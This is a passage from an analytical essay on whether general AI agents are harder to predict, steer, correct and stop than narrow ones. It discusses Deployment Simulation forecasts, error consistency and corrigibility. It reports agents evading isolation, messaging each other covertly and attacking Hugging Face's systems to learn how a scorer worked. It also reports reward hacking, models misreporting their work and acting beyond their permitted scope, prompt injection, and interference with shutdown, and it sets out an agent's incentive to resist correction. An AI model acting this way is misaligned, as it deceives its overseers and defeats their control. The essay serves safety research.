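| | Has seen every earlier artifact | 6 | 10.5 | 50.5 |

In all three systems, the predictions of the observer who stopped watching get steadily worse. An observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting the next artifact in the first system, stays equally good in the second, and gets worse in the third. A system can therefore be open-ended even if its next artifact becomes almost perfectly predictable.

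The definition supports a warning against relying on old forecasts. Sheth and colleagues apply this warning to safety. They call an artifact acceptably safe if its estimated risk is below some threshold, and they point out that a later artifact may exceed it even if earlier ones did not. This doesn't imply that monitoring is hopeless, and they recommend continuous oversight.

Monitoring has limits, though. Hughes and colleagues note that an average Go player would eventually stop learning from AlphaZero's successive versions because its style becomes too unusual to follow. The program would then no longer be open-ended for that player, but it would be no easier to oversee. People may also learn too slowly to keep up, and in Sheth and colleagues' example, they may see a dangerous discovery too late to prevent harm.

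Novelty also depends on what the observer is trying to predict. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that knows the perfect strategy for Go and predicts only how often each version of AlphaZero will win against it. The oracle would never find a version novel, but a human expert would keep being surprised by its moves. Similarly, an observer might be unable to predict the next design from a system that invents aircraft but still be certain it will be a drawing of an aircraft and not a virus. A system can keep producing new things without any of them being harmful. Sheth and colleagues likewise concede that alignment can't be derived from novelty and learnability without a notion of human values.

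### From open-ended searches to trained agents

The argument concerns a process that produces a sequence of artifacts, and a trained agent may be only one of them. Someone watching AlphaGo's training may have trouble predicting the next version of the program, but once training stops, there are no more versions to predict. The observer can then test the final version repeatedly without its policy changing. It may still surprise them in new situations, as KataGo did, but the novelty condition does not concern surprises of that kind.

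The argument applies more directly to agents that keep changing while people use them. An agent might continue to train, build a library of skills, or edit its own instructions, as the OpenClaw agent with the nightly job reportedly did. Each change produces a new version, and test results from earlier versions may no longer apply to it.

Sheth and colleagues report another incident, in which an OpenClaw agent started deleting a user's emails although the user had told it to confirm before acting. Its working memory had filled up, and the process that condensed the contents had dropped the instruction. The user could hardly have predicted when this would happen. But the agent was still working on its task and had only lost a constraint, so the incident is not an example of ever-increasing novelty. A more limited agent with the same kind of memory could fail in the same way.

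### Undecidability

Another argument for unpredictability in principle comes from the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved results that imply the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

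Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that a journal published in 2021, apply this to AI. They prove that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will harm humans:

1. Suppose that such a procedure exists and always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
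3. The new program harms humans if and only if $T$ eventually stops.
4. The procedure could therefore solve the halting problem, by checking whether the new program is harmful. Since nothing can solve the halting problem, the procedure can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that every checker fails on some program, not necessarily the same one for each. A program that prints one word and stops is still obviously harmless. A checker could also approve only the programs it can prove safe. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one.

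The theorem also doesn't separate general agents from narrow ones, because undecidability doesn't depend on how many tasks a program can do. Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off events that lead to nuclear war, yet people use their phones without worrying about it. They also discuss busy beavers, which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. One with only five working states takes 47,176,870 steps to write 4,098 symbols. It is far simpler than any chess engine and about as narrow as a program can be, but few people would guess what it does from its rules.

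Alfonseca and colleagues think superintelligence is a special case. Engineers can verify some programs by restricting them and their inputs, as they have for safety-critical jobs such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as input, which would make such restrictions unworkable.

This is a reasonable concern, but it depends on what a system can do and what it has access to, not on whether it is narrow or general. An XLand agent is general within its world, but each episode ends after 900 steps and the agent can't write programs. A narrow agent that only repairs software might write and run almost any program. Real computers also have finite memory, and developers can limit how long an agent runs. With a fixed limit, whether a program stops in time is decidable, since one can run it and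 see. The practical obstacle is the amount of computation rather than Turing's theorem, because checking every possible input would still take impossibly long for most useful programs, including chess engines.

Undecidability also doesn't prevent observers from estimating probabilities. Someone who can't prove that an agent will never delete a file without permission can still run it many times and count how often it does. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues more generally that the theorem doesn't rule out practical work on the safety of future AI systems. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that computability theory can't establish whether people could be as confident about a superintelligent system as they are about their phones.

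### Accidents of history

An open-ended search might instead be unpredictable because small accidents early on could determine what it produces. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined letting evolution run again from an earlier point, and argued that human-level intelligence probably wouldn't arise a second time.

Ecoffet and colleagues describe the evidence on whether evolution is predictable as mixed, drawing on places where it proceeded in isolation, such as Australia, species that evolved similar features independently, and experiments. They suspect that open-ended searches in computers, like evolution, may be hard to predict because the starting conditions are so far removed from the eventual products. But they also think there may be higher-level regularities that designers could predict and use.

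Unlike evolution on Earth, a search on a computer is easy to replay. Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search for a fixed time, then forking it into several copies that continue with different random numbers. The copies share a history up to the fork, so any later differences must come from accidents after it. One simple measure of how far $n$ copies diverge is the average difference between pairs:

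$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the result of copy $i$, and $d$ is the difference between two results on some feature that matters to the observer. Repeating the experiment with later forks would help show when the important accidents happen. For example, if copies forked after an hour end up very different but copies forked after a hundred hours end up alike, the important accidents probably happened between those two times.

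Predictability may well depend on which feature is being predicted. Suppose ten copies of a search like POET produce entirely different obstacle courses, but all ten produce agents that can jump over gaps. An observer could then predict that ability from the start, but not the courses. Sheth and colleagues expect small changes in an open-ended system to cascade and make it diverge quickly from its earlier path. Forked runs would test whether this divergence affects the features that matter for safety or mainly details.

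Chance can also affect ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from random parameters and involves random choices throughout. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so they couldn't measure this effect directly. But they predicted the agents' preferences fairly accurately from the histories alone, which suggests chance played a limited part in their small mazes. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison between narrow and open-ended training.

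Contingency mainly makes it hard to predict, before training, what kind of agent will emerge. Once the agent exists, the chance events that shaped it are settled, and observers can study it directly. Before training, they may be able to predict only how often each kind of agent emerges, and estimating that takes many runs. If none of ten forked runs produces a dangerous agent, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. A hundred such runs would lower that limit to about 3%, but few developers could afford to train a large system a hundred times.

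## How well can the behaviour of general agents be predicted in practice?

Few developers could train a large model a hundred times, but a developer can run a trained model millions of times and count how often it misbehaves. This count helps predict the model's behaviour after release only if the test situations resemble those in actual use. Test questions that developers write often differ from actual use, and models can often recognise them as tests.

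### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI's answer to this problem is a method called Deployment Simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and an existing model, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
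3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade the replies and count each known kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were types of forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts. They forecast the rate of each behaviour for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared these 60 forecasts with the actual rates.

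OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, gives a median error factor of 1.5. If a behaviour really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with this error would be 15 or about 7. Here are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, all per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
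|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but its predictions for harassment and fabricated facts were less accurate than assuming no change. It was closer than that assumption for 11 of all 20 behaviours, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for eight. For changes that large in forbidden content, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases across the three releases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts.

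Williams and colleagues registered only the first of their two sets of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered the second set after the release, but they hadn't yet looked at the results, so it was still a blind prediction.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers then replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the actual rates. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the real service rather than changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

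The researchers regard this as good news, because engineers can make a simulation more realistic. It is also a reason for caution, because these models are very sensitive to their surroundings. Given the same conversations, the same model behaved very differently because of technical details nobody had expected to matter.

Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

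Replaying real conversations seems to solve the problem of models recognising tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

### Simulating agents that use tools

A chat reply depends mostly on the conversation so far, but an agent's next step may depend on files, websites and other programs. Developers can't easily recreate all of these for testing, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they are trying to predict.

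Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with a coding agent. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

As a test of realism, a model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. Simulated continuations produced without the extra information passed as real only 11.6% of the time. With all of it, they passed 49.5% of the time, so the model did little better than guessing.

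The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. To test the method's accuracy, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and got misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. This test was fairly easy because the simulator could look up what the tools had returned in those sessions. They point out that the original session is less useful when a new model takes a very different path, which is also when its developers would most want a warning.

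### Why rare behaviours escape

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of replies, the chance that it never appears in $n$ simulated replies is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

Suppose a developer simulates a million replies for a service that will then produce a billion a day:

| Rate of the behaviour | Expected cases in the simulation | Chance that the simulation contains none | Expected cases per day after release |
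|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Practically zero | 100,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 99.9% | 1 |

A behaviour that occurs once in ten million replies would probably not appear in the simulation, but it would happen about 100 times a day after release. The developer would have to simulate 30 million replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

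OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A new kind of misbehaviour has to be more common than that to be found, because it must also be noticed. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real replies. If so, they could be confident of finding behaviours that occur in at least about 1 in 35,000 replies, because a behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average and very rarely fewer than ten.

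One possible solution is to replay more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correct the estimated rate for this selection. But developers have to know roughly which conversations those are. If a new model can do things that earlier models couldn't, users may never have asked for them in the old conversations.

### Do models fail the same way twice?

A rate indicates how often a model fails but not whether it fails consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study this by having a model attempt the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

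$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers then calculate what share of the total error is variance, which they call error-incoherence:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

The sums run over all tasks $i$ in a set. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means all its mistakes are inconsistent.

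Suppose two coding agents repeatedly write a program that has to pass ten checks. One agent's programs always pass the same seven checks and fail the same three. The other's have a 70% chance of passing each check. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the error is the average squared distance from 1, which is 0.30 for both agents. The consistent agent's error is all bias. For the other agent, the squared bias is $(1-0.7)^2 = 0.09$ and the variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, so its error-incoherence is $0.21/0.30 = 70\%$.

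Two agents can both fail about three checks out of ten and still differ in how predictable they are. If an agent fails the same three checks every time, an observer knows after a few attempts which ones it will fail. If its failures vary at random, even a thousand attempts only establish the failure rate.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems from GitHub, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers also trained small networks on a mathematical task.

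In all the tasks and leading models the researchers measured, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. But among attempts at the same question, the longer half still had a clearly larger variance share than the shorter half, although accuracy was similar.

Long reasoning may be a symptom of inconsistency rather than a cause, because a model might reason for longer on attempts that have already gone wrong. When models had a larger reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length is at least partly a symptom.

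As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy.

This doesn't make larger models less predictable overall, because they also made fewer errors. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, half of it variance, and a large one has an error of 0.20, of which 70% is variance. Variance makes up more of the large model's error, but it is still lower in absolute terms, at 0.14 compared with 0.20 for the small model.

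Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI systems' failures on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, knowing an agent's goal would help less in predicting its failures than many people assume. Much of the uncertainty would be in $H(A \mid G)$, the entropy that remains when the observer knows the goal.

But most of the tasks had a correct answer, and the researchers believe that the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve. The boat that circled the lagoon is an extreme example, because a more skilful agent would have circled it even more reliably.

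Inconsistent failures are in some ways easier to deal with than consistent ones. In one experiment, averaging several of o4-mini's answers to each question reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Averaging works for answering questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

The total number of inconsistent failures is also easy to forecast, as long as the failures are independent. If a thousand agents each have a 1% chance of doing something harmful on a given day, about ten will do it that day. If the agents influence each other, the daily average may still be ten, but the actual number could be zero on most days and several hundred on one.

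### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is useful evidence of how well a developer can predict its own agents' behaviour.

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't intend to release, on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were supposed to work in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off so the test would reveal their full abilities. The research model was responsible for much of what followed.

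The company invited outside investigators, whose findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, gaining control of parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

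The trouble usually started when a fault in the test gave agents an impossible task. These agents looked for another way to pass and soon worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check whether they had found them in the intended way. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't include the check the agents were worried about.

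Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach in official report*, others objected on ethical grounds, but the attack continued without them.

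Someone who knew only what the test rewarded could have predicted part of this. Reward hacking is a familiar problem, so agents that can't pass honestly may well try to cheat. That person would have found it much harder to predict that agents would give up their own chance of a pass to help others. This would also have been hard to predict from tests of one agent at a time, because the agents' choices depended on what the others were doing.

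OpenAI first described Deployment Simulation publicly only three weeks before the test began. The method could hardly have predicted the attack, because it replays ordinary work one conversation at a time, and its sample would have included nothing like a thousand agents in contact with each other, many of them working on impossible tasks.

### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI did have warnings. According to its technical report, agents in training began leaving each other messages in May through an internal service meant for something else. By late May, some had gained unauthorised internet access, and one of OpenAI's teams had noticed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents taking the ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

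In early July, the agents' activity caused the internal service to fail. Engineers repaired it and closed the security holes they had found, but the people leading the response didn't realise that the agents' messages to each other were important. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate. It was 19 July before OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to discover the attack.

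The company concedes that it could have responded faster to some of these early signals. The incident was therefore only partly unpredictable. In April, it would have been very hard to foresee. By the end of June, someone who had put the evidence together could have predicted that agents would communicate and try to get out, though probably not whom they would attack. The incident still surprised one of the METR investigators, who wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

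The reported details of the incident may still change. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though it says these agents are often unreliable. The team also didn't investigate whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or how the behaviour arose in training.

### How rewarded cheating can spread

OpenAI's investigation found evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviours behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their proper tools didn't work. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that agents sometimes earned rewards for doing so.

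This fits the way reinforcement learning works. Suppose an agent's task depends on a file it can't reach. If it gives up, it gets no reward. If it finds the file by getting around a restriction, it may get the full reward, and training will then strengthen whatever led it to try. The agent could learn something narrow, such as how to find a certain kind of file, or something broad, such as that restrictions are obstacles to get around.

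An agent that learned a broad lesson from training would be much harder to predict, because a fault in one set of training tasks could affect its behaviour in unrelated situations. The timing suggests that the research model may have learned such a lesson. OpenAI notes that the model had trained during the period when agents could message each other and reach the internet. It then did both during security tests, rather than in the training tasks where agents first did them.

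Still, this explanation was put together after the event. The same model might have behaved this way without those rewards, simply because it was persistent and good at finding security flaws. To measure how far cheating spreads, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one on flawed tasks and one on the same tasks with the flaws corrected, and compare how the copies behave on unrelated tasks.

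If cheating spreads in this way, developers could make their agents more predictable by finding and fixing faulty training tasks. This is harder with millions of tasks than with one, and the designers of the boat race missed the problem even though they had only one scoring rule to check. But the boat could not affect anything outside the game, so the worst it could do was drive in circles.

### Regular trends and irregular behaviours

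While individual behaviours can take developers by surprise, the overall improvement of language models has been fairly regular. The best-known pattern is a power law, which Hägele and colleagues give in the form

$$\ell(N) \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's average error in predicting text, $N$ is the number of parameters and $\alpha$ is a constant that researchers estimate from smaller models. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, a model ten times as large would have an error about 21% lower. Similar laws relate the error to the amount of training data and computing power, so before training a model, developers can estimate how well it will predict text.

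Misbehaviour has followed no such law. Williams and colleagues report how often four successive models produced various kinds of forbidden content in real use, per 100,000 replies:

| Content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
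| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |

Only the figures in the last row move steadily in one direction. Of the nine kinds of content with these figures, six changed direction at least once. The rate of hate content tripled between the first two models and then fell by half, so someone who had seen only the first change might have expected a further rise.

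Some of this may have little to do with the models themselves. Rates often varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next, perhaps because OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions or because users asked for different things. The rates for extremism are also so low that a handful of cases can change them a lot.

Averages should be more regular than single behaviours. Average error combines a model's performance on a vast number of predictions, so gains and losses on particular ones largely cancel out. Pretraining also directly reduces average error. How often a model lies about its tools, by contrast, is a side effect of many decisions about its later training, which developers may change with every release.

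Capability trends also don't measure what a model will do with its abilities, which safety often depends on. Someone extrapolating from earlier models' security skills might have predicted that agents would be able to break into a company's systems in 2026. They couldn't have predicted from the trend that agents would do so during a test, or that they would do it because of a scorer.

### No matching evidence on narrow agents

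All this evidence concerns language models, so it can't show whether general agents are harder to predict than narrow ones. To find out, researchers would have to predict the behaviour of both kinds of agent with the same method and compare the errors.

The mathematical task in Hägele and colleagues' study is the closest thing to a narrow case. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Although these networks had only one objective, their errors also became less consistent with each step. Larger networks had lower error overall, but variance made up a larger share of it.

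This suggests that inconsistency comes partly from acting over many steps, not only from being general. But the networks learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and the researchers didn't train a general counterpart for comparison.

Deployment Simulation would be easy to apply to a narrow agent. A developer could take positions from old Go games, have a new version of the program choose the next move, and forecast how often it will make a certain kind of mistake in real games. The largest source of error in OpenAI's forecasts would almost disappear, because the program needs only the position and the rules, and the simulation could copy both exactly.

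The forecasts for the Go program would therefore probably be better, but this advantage would come from the simplicity of the board, not from the program's single goal. An agent with one goal that had to work with the same files, websites and users as a language model would be much harder to simulate. The forecasts for the Go program could still fail badly if opponents found a new style of play, as KataGo's opponents did, because the old games would contain no examples of it.

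## Are general agents harder to steer, correct and stop?

People can control an agent without being able to predict it. For example, they can switch off a chess engine even if they can't reliably predict its next move. They can also fail to control an agent whose behavior was predictable. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had enough evidence to predict that its agents would try to get out of their test, but it didn't stop them in time.

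Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, call an AI system controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it runs, and if it stays useful when they don't. Their definition leaves out retraining, which is often the only way to change a narrow agent. With retraining included, control has four parts:

| Part of control | Narrow agent | General agent |
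|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Needs new training for each task | Needs only a new instruction, but has to interpret it |
| Limiting the means | Has few possible actions, which designers can list | Has more possible actions than anyone can list |
| Correcting the agent | Needs retraining, which affects one task | Accepts instructions or retraining, but retraining can affect other tasks |
| Stopping the agent | Stops when someone ends the program | Stops in the same way, but may leave other processes running or try to avoid it |

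### Setting the task

A narrow agent's task is set during training. To correct OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which drove in circles instead of finishing the race, its designers would have had to change the reward function and retrain it. XLand agents, by contrast, switched to a new goal mid-episode without apparent difficulty, and people can redirect a language-model agent with a sentence. This improves control because designers who asked for the wrong thing can change their request within seconds.

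Instructions can also set how much freedom an agent has. OpenAI's developer guide for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, includes prompts for this purpose. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the prompts instruct the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working. It should ask the user only if the task's scope changes significantly, it is blocked, or the user has to make a decision, and it should also check before doing anything irreversible or destructive. A developer who wants a more cautious agent can write stricter rules.

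But these rules leave a lot to the model's judgement, such as what counts as a big change in scope, whereas an XLand goal is either true or false in every state of the world. The same instruction can also affect different models differently. OpenAI suggests that developers moving to GPT-6.2 Astra reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because the new model already writes more briefly than earlier ones.

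General agents are easy to instruct, which also creates a weakness that narrow agents seldom have. An attacker can put text that looks like an instruction in a web page or an email, and a language-model agent that reads it might follow it. This is called prompt injection. An opponent can trick a Go program into a bad move but can't give it a different job, because its only input is the board. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.1 Terra, a model that operates desktop software, resisted prompt injection well in tests. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and attackers will try things that it didn't.

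### Limiting the means

OpenAI gives reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software as an example of work for Terra, but the model also meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if, given suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from only a high-level goal. OpenAI therefore has to protect against misuse of Terra's other abilities even when a customer only wants invoices copied, whereas a narrow program that reads invoices wouldn't need such protections.

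AlphaZero can only make legal moves, so its designers know every means it has of winning. An agent with a command line has far more options, and engineers may not think of them all. As a rough illustration, suppose that a restriction has $m$ possible ways around it and that engineers have a 1% chance of overlooking each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one remains open is

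$$1 - 0.99^m$$

If engineers have an independent 1% chance of missing each way around a restriction, their chance of missing at least one is about 5% when there are five ways and 87% when there are 200. Equally careful engineers will therefore protect a system with fewer workarounds much better.

Loose instructions make this worse. People rarely list everything an agent must not do, because they assume the limits are obvious. Someone who asks an agent to reduce storage costs probably won't think to forbid it from moving files to another department's account.

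Still, what an agent can do depends on its access as well as its abilities. A general agent whose only tool enters invoices can't do much more than a narrow one. After its agents' security incidents in 2026, OpenAI cut off its most capable models' internet access before it resumed training them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). But people usually want a general agent because it can find its own way to do a job, and each restriction makes it less useful for that.

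### Correcting the agent

Instructions are the quickest way to correct a general agent, but the correction may not last. When the OpenClaw agent's memory filled up, it lost the instruction to ask first and deleted its user's emails. Retraining lasts longer, but its effects are harder to contain. Retraining a Go program affects only how it plays Go, while retraining a language model may also change how it does unrelated tasks. InstructGPT's training in English carried over to French, which was useful, but it would be harmful if cheating spread in the same way.

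Retraining doesn't always fully correct narrow agents, either. Brown and Young's maze agents kept some preferences from their first goal after training on a second.

People also need to know what an agent did in order to correct it. A Go program's moves are all visible on the board, but a general agent may work for hours across many files and websites, and its user may read only its summary. If the summary is misleading, the user won't know anything needs correcting.

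### GPT-6.1 Astra and its authorised scope

OpenAI had trouble both limiting a model's means and relying on its reports with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September, it said it had shelved the model because internal tests showed that it didn't meet the company's safety and alignment standards. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, and in some cases used external tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

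GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved by becoming less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A broken link and a refused permission both prevent an agent from finishing its task, but its user would want it to get around only the broken link. A chess program doesn't have this problem, because the rules already exclude every move it shouldn't make.

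Despite this trade-off, a new model isn't necessarily harder to control. OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Terra, which it did release, stays within scope more often than the older GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety. OpenAI found that the model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra it had released. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign of decline.

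The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a more capable general agent can be worse at staying within its limits, but neither Rai nor Digital Trends gives a rate, so it is weaker evidence of how much worse. The decision also shows that a developer can notice such a problem before release and act on it.

### Stopping the agent

Any program stops if someone shuts down the computer it runs on, but timing matters more for a general agent than for a chess program. If an agent acts every five seconds and a person needs ten minutes to notice a problem and respond, the agent will have taken 120 actions by then. Some of these, such as sending an email, may be impossible to undo.

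The agent may also have started a process that keeps running after the agent is stopped. Another OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that edited its instructions, and closing the agent's current session would not necessarily have cancelled the job. Stopping an agent can also cause damage, for example if it is halfway through moving a database. These problems come mostly from what the agent has access to, and a narrow program that managed the same database could cause them too.

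An agent that understands its situation could also try to avoid being stopped. In some experiments, language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, though how often this happens depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

### Corrigibility

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it, including by changing its goals or switching it off, and doesn't try to stop or mislead them. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist correction, because it judges any change by the goal it has now.

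Suppose that an agent expects to achieve $V_{\text{keep}}$ if people leave it alone. If they change it or switch it off, it expects only $V_{\text{change}}$, which it also measures by its present goal. The probability that they will do so is $p$ unless it interferes, and interfering costs it $c$, including the risk of getting caught. Interfering then makes sense for the agent if

$$p \, (V_{\text{keep}} - V_{\text{change}}) > c$$

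For example, an agent whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible has a reason to resist if it knows that its developers might retrain it to play Go instead, because the retrained agent would win almost no chess games. If the developers planned to make it better at chess, $V_{\text{change}}$ would be higher than $V_{\text{keep}}$ and it would have a reason to cooperate. The same calculation gives Russell's coffee robot a reason to avoid being switched off.

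AlphaZero never acts on a reason to resist being corrected or stopped, because its input and its moves are limited to the board. So a narrow agent may have a fixed goal but be unable to prevent people from changing it. A general agent that works in the real world may have the knowledge and means to resist, so it matters more whether it has a reason to.

If a general agent has no built-in goal, the answer depends on what it has instead:

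- It may aim to complete its current instruction. The inequality then applies for as long as the task lasts, so it has little reason to resist interruption during a two-minute game but might have a strong one during a month-long project.
- It may aim to satisfy whatever instruction is in force. Changing the instruction then costs it nothing. Switching it off might, because it couldn't satisfy any later instructions, unless it treats a request to shut down as an instruction like any other.
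- It may have drives that it picked up in training and that nobody chose. It could then have reasons to resist that its developers can't foresee, because they don't know what $V$ measures.

Humans are an example of the last case, since most parents would refuse a drug that made them stop caring about their children.

Lacking a built-in goal therefore removes one predictable reason for an agent to resist correction, but it doesn't make the agent corrigible, because it may leave other reasons that developers can't predict. This argument assumes that the agent plans ahead and weighs the consequences. An agent that acts mostly from habit might accept or resist correction simply because its training reinforced that behavior. Ecoffet and colleagues raise whether an evolved agent is indifferent to being turned off as a question for safety research, but they don't answer it.

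### ControlBench: do agents yield to restrictions?

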